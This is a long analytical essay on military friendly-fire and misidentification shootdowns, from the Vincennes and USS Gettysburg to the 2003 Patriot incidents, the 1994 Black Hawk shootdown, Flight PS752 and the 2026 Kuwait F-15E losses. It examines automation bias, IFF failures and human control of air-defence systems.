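Nearly everything in this list would have been true of any airliner on that route that morning. The formal rules required the crew to positively identify an aircraft before attacking it, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Crowe's argument reverses this, because the aircraft has to prove that it is harmless. In practice the crew operated under something close to weapons free, though no one had declared it. Crist seems to have seen part of the problem, since he ordered a correction to the directive that labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

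The crew's experience probably made that label seem more reliable than it was. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, including 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Those figures cover only aircraft that had already looked suspicious enough to challenge. Across the Gulf, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in one week. The airline schedule listed ten flights from Bandar Abbas that Sunday, though some were apparently legs of the same journey, while the F-14s had flown about one patrol a day. Investigators also had no record of an F-14 bombing a ship. The danger was real, since Iranian F-4s had fired at a tanker as recently as February, but an unidentified aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was much more likely to be on a flight to Dubai or Tehran than on its way to attack a cruiser.

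### The Gettysburg runs out of friendly aircraft

The Gettysburg ran air defence for the USS Harry S. Truman's carrier strike group. Hours before the shootdown, the group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis hit back sooner than the crew expected. A US official told The War Zone that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that more drones were reported in the air (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). So the crew had good reason to expect cruise missiles.

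The Gettysburg's crew knew much less about where friendly aircraft would be. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of tanker ships had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two. The crew took no part in planning the strikes, and members of the watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

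The cues then failed together when the jets came back during a change of watch. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the group's radar aircraft was also having radar trouble. The ship's IFF equipment and Link 16, the data network over which friendly aircraft share their positions, had been failing on and off for weeks, and Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command, and that the people on watch did not know the IFF was out.

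The crew's ignorance of the IFF faults mattered more than the faults themselves. A crew that doesn't know its IFF is broken will count an aircraft's failure to reply against it, even though the silence shows nothing. The watch also thought that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so it tagged the incoming jets "unknown" and concluded that they were cruise missiles. The reasoning was sound given what the watch believed, but the IFF was faulty and friendly aircraft were still in the air.

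Within about a minute, the Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets. The crew of the first, which was working as a tanker, saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed about 100 feet from the other jet. Air Force Times reports that investigators found the cruiser had also targeted a third jet but had not fired on it.

By then people elsewhere in the strike group had begun to see the mistake. A military lawyer on the staff noticed friendly "blue" tracks where the screen had shown an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire. But for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off.

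### "Neither reasonable nor prudent"

The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, with many conclusions and all the disciplinary actions blacked out. It held several levels of command responsible but put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

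The phrase means that Hodges was judged against all the information available to him, not only what he believed when he fired. The investigators accepted that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him recover it, and that some of the decisions behind this were beyond his control. But they found that he had been able to understand and address both the equipment faults and his crew's lack of proficiency. According to the report, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025), "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly.

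In 1988 the Pentagon applied a more lenient standard. Crowe considered what Rogers believed at the time and concluded that Rogers had no other prudent course. Fogarty also called the decision prudent, given the information that Rogers had and used. But the information available aboard the Vincennes showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside an air corridor, with no Mode II reply in the main system. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on that system alone. Rogers would probably have failed the standard that the Navy applied to Hodges.

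The stricter standard is more useful for finding causes, because a captain who believes a false report will always look prudent if he is judged by his own belief. It can also be unfair, because it judges him as if he had all the information held by dozens of people and machines, including some that never reached him. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted part of the responsibility and wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

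### Time, contrary evidence and dissent

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to fire | Captain, with headquarters' agreement | Captain, whose ship ran the group's air defence |
| What the crew expected | An F-14 attack | More cruise missiles |
| Identification cues | Working, but one misread and others ignored | IFF, data link and radar coverage all degraded |
| Contrary evidence | Climb, air corridor, main IFF record | Friendly tracks on other screens, the jets' planned return |
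| Time | Seven minutes from detection to decision | About a minute between the two missiles |
| Dissent | One officer suggested an airliner | No effective challenge before firing |

Neither captain seems to have received an independent identification from outside his ship before it fired its first missile. Aboard the Sides, the captain and two operators had judged the airliner harmless, but the investigation's timeline records no message telling the Vincennes so. The task force commander in Bahrain could only repeat the Vincennes's own identification back to it. The Gettysburg was the ship responsible for air defence, so people in the same room misidentified the aircraft and decided to fire on it.

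Both crews were short of time and relied on shortcuts, but some checks would have taken only seconds. Rogers's air defence officer had the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the report of a descent without looking. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Investigators faulted the Gettysburg's crew for the opposite mistake, relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Telling crews to trust their instruments would therefore have helped on the Vincennes but done harm on the Gettysburg. A crew needs a second source that can fail independently of the first, and needs to know which of its sources are working.

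U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown partly to a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up, and persisting, when a superior seems to be making a mistake. On the Vincennes, the officer who suggested that the aircraft was an airliner got only a raised hand in reply, and according to Crowe no one else in the combat information centre disputed the F-14 label. The most forceful backup came from the coordinator, who was wrong. He repeated his warning in every gap on the network and was shouting by the end, because he feared that his superiors were losing track of the aircraft. Encouraging people to speak up does not help much if the most insistent person is mistaken, unless each objection also makes somebody check the evidence.

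Hodges was surprised that evening when commanders gave strike jets the new task of defending the group against drones and missiles, and he called his superiors to voice concern. The change put more friendly aircraft into the airspace that his crew was watching for missiles.

### Thirty-six years of better equipment

The Gettysburg could recognise friendly aircraft in ways that the Vincennes could not have used on an Iranian airliner. US aircraft carried military transponders and reported their positions over a secure network. If these systems had worked, the jets would probably have appeared as friendly and the crew would not have considered firing. Better networks also allowed the strike group to learn of the mistake within moments, but no order to stop came for almost five minutes.

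But the equipment also gave the crew more to rely on and more faults to monitor. On both ships, an unidentified track coming from the expected direction during an attack was enough for the captain to fire. New sensors make such tracks less common but don't change how a crew responds to those that remain.

Two shootdowns are not enough to show whether mistakes have become rarer. More than 30 US surface warships took part in the recent fighting, and nobody has published how many friendly or civilian aircraft they tracked without incident. A Navy officer told reporters that the Gettysburg's IFF fault turned up "across the board", which means that other crews had been defending themselves in the same waters with equipment that could fail to identify friendly aircraft.

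## What did the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show about automatic engagement?

Crew members misidentified aircraft on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq the error came from the software of the US Army's Patriot missile system. Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar first. The incidents have become a standard warning about automatic weapons, although a human crew decided to launch in the first one.

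### How an aircraft became a missile

Patriot's radar and computer detect and classify objects the same way in semi-automatic and automatic mode. Only semi-automatic mode requires an operator's consent to launch, but in either mode the operator can abort the missile in flight.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley, the Army psychologist, that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army told crews not to use automatic mode when it fielded Patriot in 1984. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to control each step. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army came home proud of Patriot and kept relying on automatic mode.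 In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this reliance, but it had no effect.

The Patriot computer classifies a track as a missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

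Mislabelling the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile brought it within the Patriot batteries' standing permission to fire. In Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

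As far as the Patriot crews could tell, they were shooting at missiles. A ban on firing at aircraft would have changed nothing unless it also made someone check that the apparent missile was not an aircraft. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's head of operational testing, missed this when he asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all in a war in which no Iraqi aircraft flew. The Los Angeles Times quoted him in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* in April 2003.

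### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, it had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on the screen, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery challenged the track by IFF and received no reply, so the crew fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

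The battery could send the encrypted IFF challenge, Mode 4, but the Tornado did not answer it. The British board concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. It found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any challenge during the flight. Ground staff had tested the transponder before the engines started, and a British missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft reported nothing wrong. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but a crew who thought theirs was working would have had no reason to use it.

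Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if Mode 1 still worked after the fault that disabled Mode 4, and the Ministry of Defence summary does not establish that it did.

The crew could easily have given the unanswered challenge too much weight. The software had already used the lack of a reply to classify the track as a missile, so anyone who treated the missile symbol and the lack of a reply as separate reasons to fire was counting the same evidence twice.

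The crew also had little outside help. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado as well. Its flight path was about to change, and the board believed the software would then have reclassified it. But the Army had trained crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and a crew that waits when the missile is real may not survive.

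### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery but injured nobody. The crew had left the system on automatic to take cover, and the radar had misidentified the aircraft as an enemy, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). If so, the operators formally had the power to stop an engagement but could not use it.

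The pilot also misidentified his target. The Defense Science Board describes the incident simply as an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy one. His warning equipment could show that a missile radar was tracking him, but perhaps not whose radar it was. Coyle thought the pilot had done the right thing, and the battery may well have been a danger to him even though it was American.

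Patriot radars had already locked on to other allied aircraft. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, which quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, some crews had to manoeuvre hard and call a radar plane to get the battery to break off. Patriot units therefore tracked friendly aircraft as possible targets on an unknown number of occasions besides the two shootdowns and the F-16 incident.

### Why the standby order did not save the F/A-18

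Hawley thinks that commanders put the launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss because they wanted a "second look" before each shot.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command post, which also designated the track as a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. US Central Command found that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The resulting launch killed Lieutenant Nathan White.

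Accounts of the order to fire differ. The Washington Post reports that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. But according to the official summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status". This is closer to Hawley's version, in which the tactical director never meant to fire.

Accounts also differ on what the batteries had detected. In its summary, Central Command attributed the shootdown to a misidentified jet but did not explain how a jet could be mistaken for a much faster missile. Hawley wrote in 2011 that the system had misclassified the jet, but in 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false track where there was no object. On his later account, the interceptor, which has its own seeker, searched for the missile near the end of its flight and found the F/A-18 instead.

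False tracks were a known problem. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, described operators seeing "spurious targets" labelled as ballistic missiles, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, records that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell each other about the anomalies they were seeing. A crew that saw its first false missile therefore could not know that another crew had already seen one.

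The standby order failed mainly because it stopped launches without improving identification. The classification criteria and the IFF equipment did not change. The command post that made the second check relied on the batteries' own reports, and the second battery may have repeated the first one's mistake for the same reason. According to Hawley, the order also made the last safeguard depend on people remembering which mode the batteries were in.

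| | Tornado, 23 March | F-16, 24 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Foe, type not reported | Ballistic missile |
| IFF result | No Mode 4 reply, Mode 1 codes not loaded | Not reported | Not reported |
| Time to decide | About a minute | Not reported | Not reported, but the second battery's report came within seconds |
| Communications | Radio relay through another battery | Not reported | In contact with the command post |
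| Who fired | The crew | The F-16's pilot; the battery did not fire | A launcher in automatic mode, after an order from the command post |

Patriot units fired no more missiles in that war after the Air Force took away their authority to fire. The new rule could have led to deaths if Iraq had fired more ballistic missiles, but it led to none.

The Army later replaced the standby practice with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes this as a step back from fully automated engagement. The setting would have prevented the misunderstanding over "ready", but it might not have saved the F/A-18, because an operator who believed the aircraft was a missile could still have consented.

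### The counts behind 18%

Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, gave Patriot's friendly fire rate as 18% of engagements. His 2011 article lists 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which gives the same rate. The F-16 is not included because the battery never fired.

This is the share of engagements that were mistakes. The chance that Patriot would shoot down a passing friendly aircraft was tiny. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot destroyed about one aircraft for every 20,500 of them. Even that rate may overstate how error-prone the system was, because several batteries could observe the same flight. If each of some 60 batteries had seen every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board also put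 the number of possible observations in the millions, and pointed out that with so many, even very unlikely failures could cause a shootdown.

The 18% figure also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. With the same two mistakes and 90 Iraqi missiles to shoot at, it would have been about 2%. The sample is also so small that, even if we treat the 11 engagements as independent trials, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The figure is therefore a poor forecast for another war, though it describes that one fairly.

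Patriot's record also includes successes against ballistic missiles. The Board was satisfied from other sensors that eight of the nine engagements had succeeded, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles did any damage or killed anyone in the coalition forces. The Army had greatly exaggerated Patriot's results in 1991, so critics had reason to doubt early claims of a perfect record, but the Board's finding was better supported than those claims.

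There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. The Board thought that largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but suited these conditions poorly. It wanted more operator involvement, which would require different software, displays and training.

### Effective control

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews at work.

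The team concluded that the crews had lost effective control. Hawley's definition of effective control, given in Armed Forces Journal, is that operators, not the automated system, make the final decisions about engagements. This requires the crew to have both the technical means to understand what is going on around them and enough expertise to see what the information means.

The opposite is nominal control, or control in name only. US policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons without clearly defining it, and Hawley complains that officials consider the requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

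Semi-automatic mode would not have made the Tornado's crew any safer. According to the British account, the battery's operators decided to fire. But they had almost no information from outside the battery, and their training had taught them to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. Although they controlled the launch, they did not have effective control of the decision. Having to press another button would not have given them better information or a reason to doubt what they had.

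Hawley's team mostly blamed decisions that others had made years earlier. Designers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the rest, a job that people do badly. Crews then relied too much on the machine, an example of automation bias. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "blind faith in technology" of Patriot's developers and users, and said training emphasised rote drills over critical thinking.

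Other Army documents support this. A lessons-learned briefing quoted by Government Executive warned that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". The U.S. Army information paper adds that knowledge of the data loaded into Patriot at start-up, and of how it affected the air battle, was "minimal". Crews with these gaps would struggle to judge when Patriot's label for a target was likely to be wrong.

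Hawley had a stake in the conclusion, because he had predicted trouble and his account supports that prediction. He also had no comparison group of well-trained crews in the same situations. But the Defense Science Board finished its own work in June 2004, months before his team reported, and also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

### Which explanation do the inquiries support?

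A failed transponder is the simplest explanation of the Tornado's loss, but it explains little about the F/A-18's. The British board was clear that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the Tornado's classification as a missile and the launch. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also blamed the transponder, and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and that there was no negligence. No published finding blames the F/A-18's IFF, and if the batteries were tracking interference, there was no transponder to reply.

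The problem went beyond one broken transponder. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. One cause, shown in earlier tests, was that too many challenges overloaded the transponders. Because friendly aircraft so often failed to reply, the designers should not have given so much weight to a missing reply.

The evidence on missing network links is mixed. Better links would probably have helped the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado. But the batteries that engaged the F/A-18 were linked to their command post, and those links spread the mistake and made it more convincing. The Board wanted links that would let Patriot compare its tracks with those of radar aircraft and Aegis ships. Another type of sensor might have shown two Navy jets on their way home, whereas another Patriot battery could more easily share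 the same error. Even inside one battery, Patriot's manufacturer told the Los Angeles Times, the two operators confirm targets together from "exactly the same display", so the second operator does not add a second source of information.

Training explains why the crews believed the computer, but not why the computer was wrong. It also cannot explain the F-16 incident if no operator was at the console. Training probably mattered most for the Tornado, where a short delay would have changed the classification.

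The remaining explanation, faulty classification, is the only one of the four that applies to all three incidents, if we count a false track as a classification error. The strongest support comes from the British board, which said that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. But with tighter criteria, the system could miss a type of missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

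None of the inquiries blamed the shootdowns on classification alone. The British board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them, and Ivor Caplin, the junior defence minister who presented its findings to Parliament, stressed in his written statement that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). One factor was that planners had drawn up the aircraft's routes home without taking into account the Patriot batteries and their likely arcs of fire. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

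McCarthy's (2013) MIT thesis on the Tornado shootdown, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, uses a method that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. This suits the evidence better than looking for a single cause. The transponder broke, but the software applied its criteria as written and the crew followed their rules. Repairing the transponder would have saved that Tornado, but the next friendly aircraft that failed to answer while descending towards a battery would still have looked like a missile.

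By December 2004, the Army had added satellite radio at battalion command posts and improved the software that classifies and correlates tracks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). It also began teaching crews to question the system's labels. Yet in 2017 Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its plan and crews faced a situation they had not trained for.

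## Why do units fire on aircraft that someone else knows to be harmless?

The isolated Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no good way to find out whose aircraft it was, but in another case the correct identification existed and did not reach the people allowed to fire. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force pilots over northern Iraq were in radio contact with a radar plane whose crew had spoken to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters about half an hour earlier. The pilots twice told that crew about slow, unknown contacts ahead. Nobody replied that these might be the Black Hawks, and the pilots shot both down, killing all 26 people aboard.

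### Two air operations in one sky

The fighters and the helicopters both belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition effort to protect Iraq's Kurds after the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, and its fighters patrolled this no-fly zone. The helicopters, which were Black Hawks, carried officers and supplies within it. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress based on more than 160 interviews, describes how poorly the fighter and helicopter flights were coordinated.

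Under the Air Force's plan, fighters entered the zone first each day and searched it with radar, and no other aircraft were supposed to enter until they had finished. The daily schedule listed flying times, but the Black Hawks' entry read only "as required" because their plans kept changing. The two F-15 pilots who flew first that day therefore had reason to expect no friendly aircraft ahead of them.

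The AWACS radar plane was supposed to identify every unknown aircraft. But one controller aboard handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone, and another handled those inside it, on a different radio frequency. The Black Hawks stayed on the first controller's frequency after they entered the zone, so they could not hear the fighter pilots discussing them.

At 9:54 the helicopters reported they were leaving the town of Zakhu, and a controller marked them as friendly on his screen. At 10:12 they flew into mountains and their radar returns disappeared. At 10:21 another controller, who thought they had landed, got permission to remove the friendly symbols. One minute later the lead F-15 pilot reported a slow, low contact, and the controller answered that he saw nothing there. At 10:25 the pilot reported it again. This time the controller said he had a radar return there but did not say whose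 it might be.

The radar plane was also receiving the helicopters' IFF replies. They began intermittently about seven minutes before the shootdown, became more frequent over the next three minutes and then were continuous for two. After that, the fighters and helicopters appeared too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

Nobody has established why the F-15s received no lasting reply from the Black Hawks. The president of the accident board blamed a wrong code. The Black Hawks were still sending the Mode I code that the coalition used outside the zone, not the one it used inside. But an Air Force task force later found that, with the settings the lead pilot described, two of his challenges should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. On the day of the shootdown, the pilot said he had at first received a friendly reply in Mode IV, the encrypted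 mode that the Tornado failed to answer in 2003. Nine days later he testified that the reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to a quirk of the equipment.

The pilots then had to identify the contacts by eye. The leader flew past at about 450 knots, some 500 feet above the helicopters and 1,000 feet to one side, and looked for three to four seconds. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on stub wings, roughly where a Hind, a Soviet-designed attack helicopter that Iraq flew, carries weapons. They also had American flags painted on them, but the accident board thought the pilots were unlikely to have made out any markings at that speed and distance. The leader reported two Hinds. His wingman, who looked for two to three seconds from further away, said "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters.

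The leader told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and that the helicopters were not behaving in a hostile way. He relied heavily on their location, taking them for Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, though he accepted that Syria and Iran also flew Hinds. He treated the location as evidence only because he did not know that American helicopters were flying there.

One officer aboard the radar plane, called the airborne command element, had the authority to stop the attack. Standing orders required pilots to report to him whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, which officials said was meant to slow things down while headquarters checked. The pilots did not call him. He knew about the intercept anyway, but he was thinking about a possible Iraqi trap and testified that he had no idea they would act so quickly. A week earlier, an officer in the same post had overheard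 F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft outside the zone. They ignored him several times before he managed to call them off.

Armed forces usually let the shooter decide alone because there is no time to ask, but these pilots had plenty of time. According to the mission director, they could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could have crossed the 36th parallel.

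### Practical drift and the case against the pilots

A well-known explanation of the shootdown is "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do from what written procedures require. Snook, an Army officer who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, describes it in *Friendly Fire*. A rule written for a whole operation can seem like a nuisance to a unit that rarely deals with the others. The unit finds an easier way of working, nothing goes wrong, and the easier way becomes normal. Trouble comes when two units that have drifted apart suddenly depend on each other, because each assumes the other still follows the rules.

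Other Black Hawk pilots said that they routinely used the code for outside the zone while flying inside it, and that nobody had ever corrected them. The standing orders named Modes II and IV as the main way to recognise friendly aircraft, but the lead F-15 pilot briefed that his flight would use Modes I and IV. This left out Mode II, in which the Black Hawks were sending the correct code.

Drift also changes what silence on the radio is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contact is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, that the radar plane never calls a hostile aircraft friendly, and that it warns pilots about a friendly one 80% of the time. If the pilots hear no warning, the chance that the contact is friendly is:

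(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17

If the crew has drifted into giving the warning only 20% of the time, the same silence leaves a 44% chance that the contact is friendly. A pilot who believes the crew follows procedure will assume the chance is only 17%.

Other accounts put more of the blame on the pilots. Officials told GAO that F-15 crews in the operation had a discipline problem, and that near collisions and unsafe take-offs had prompted a safety meeting some weeks earlier. The task force commander also suspected rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only fighter kill. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, and in his opinion the F-15 pilots would have lost their chance at a kill if they had involved the chain of command. This is a guess about motive, and the commander received a letter of admonition over the shootdown. The lead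 pilot explained his brief look differently, saying he had stayed high for as long as he could because he was worried about ground fire, the terrain and enemy aircraft.

Drift does not explain very well why the pilots did not call the command officer, because they had probably been reminded of the rule recently. A representative of the accident board said that such calls "may not have been common practice" by then, which suggests drift. But after the incident a week earlier, the director of operations had told the F-15 detachment's representative that the command officer's word was final and that the orders must be followed. GAO could not establish whether the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at that meeting, but officials said that the fighter crews all knew about the episode.

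Investigators repeatedly found that one person's mistake excused another's. One advised against charging the radar plane's officers with negligent homicide, because they could not have foreseen the pilots' misidentification, which was an independent act. Another recommended dropping the charges against the wingman, because the leader had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The radar plane's senior director was the only officer to face a court martial, and the court acquitted him.

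In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey treat the shootdown as a lack of adequate control over safety at each level of the organisation. This explains why so many safeguards failed on the same morning better than blaming a single culprit does. But it does not excuse the pilots for looking so briefly when they had time to look again. The wingman himself said, "We should have taken another pass". It is less clear that a call to the command officer would have changed the outcome. GAO declined to predict whether it would have, and an officer already worried about an Iraqi trap might have let the attack go ahead.

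### An airliner that the controllers had cleared

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran for Kyiv on the morning of 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defence crews were waiting for an American response. Iran had not closed its airspace to airliners. Minutes after take-off, an air defence unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired two missiles at the Boeing 737, and all 176 people aboard died.

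Iranian air traffic controllers knew what the aircraft was because they had cleared it to leave. They also needed military approval for each departure that morning, so at least some people in the armed forces knew about the flight too.

According to the 2021 final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, the unit had moved its launcher without realigning it properly, which put its bearings out by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's main airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without an answer, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft.

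Because of the misalignment, better communication might not have been enough. If the command centre had warned the operator about an airliner leaving the airport, he would have looked at his screen and seen an object somewhere else, flying in a different direction. The warning would have helped only if he had realised that his bearings were wrong, but he could have obeyed a direct order not to fire without matching anything to his screen.

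The operator's authority to fire is disputed. According to the Iranian report, the procedures did not allow him to fire without approval if he could not reach his command centre. By that account, he lacked the standing permission that American doctrine gives a cut-off Patriot battery. Canada's forensic team, in its own report of June 2021, did not accept that a few low-ranking people could account for the disaster. It also blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open and failing to keep proper control of their missile units, and it complained that Iran had offered little evidence for its version.

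If the Iranian account is right, the rule requiring permission to fire was sound, but nothing physically stopped a frightened operator from breaking it. If Iran had let its operators fire on their own judgement that night, the decision to fire was a foreseeable result of that standing order, and Iran's commanders would have had good reason to deny the order afterwards because other states were pressing legal claims. In either case, the launcher could fire when the radio link failed. A rule requiring permission protects an airliner only if the launcher cannot fire when the operator's call fails, and an air defence force that expects an enemy to jam its radios will be reluctant to build its launchers that way.

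### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The confirmed facts about the F-15Es that Kuwait's forces shot down in March 2026 come mostly from a short press release by US Central Command (CENTCOM), *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The three jets went down at 11:03 p.m. Washington time on 1 March, just after 7 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. CENTCOM wrote that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake, that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, and that the cause was under investigation. The Aviationist recorded that Kuwait's defence ministry had at first said only that several US warplanes had crashed.

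*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reported that the US Congressional Research Service also lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire. That classification alone does not explain why anyone fired on them.

The rest of the account depends on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal cited three people familiar with the first reports, who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, and a US official who said that one pilot had launched three missiles. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* quotes that passage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported similar information from its own sources, but Central Command declined to comment on it. The official statement does not contradict these reports, since fighters are part of a country's air defences.

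Video that appeared a few days later seems to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes the footage as probably genuine but unconfirmed, and as showing a heat-seeking missile fired within visual range. Firing from that range would make the mistake harder to understand, because the pilot could have looked at the aircraft.

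A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that he had no idea how anyone could make this mistake, unless a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot had then "seen what he wanted to see". He found even that barely plausible. He could imagine a pilot launching one missile by accident, but not three.

A single mistake may explain all three shots. If the pilot or his controller decided once that a group of aircraft was Iranian, the pilot could have fired on all three jets without identifying each one separately. American doctrine warns that formation assessment can lead to this kind of error. The F-15 pilots of 1994 destroyed two helicopters after a single misidentification, and the Gettysburg fired on two jets in quick succession.

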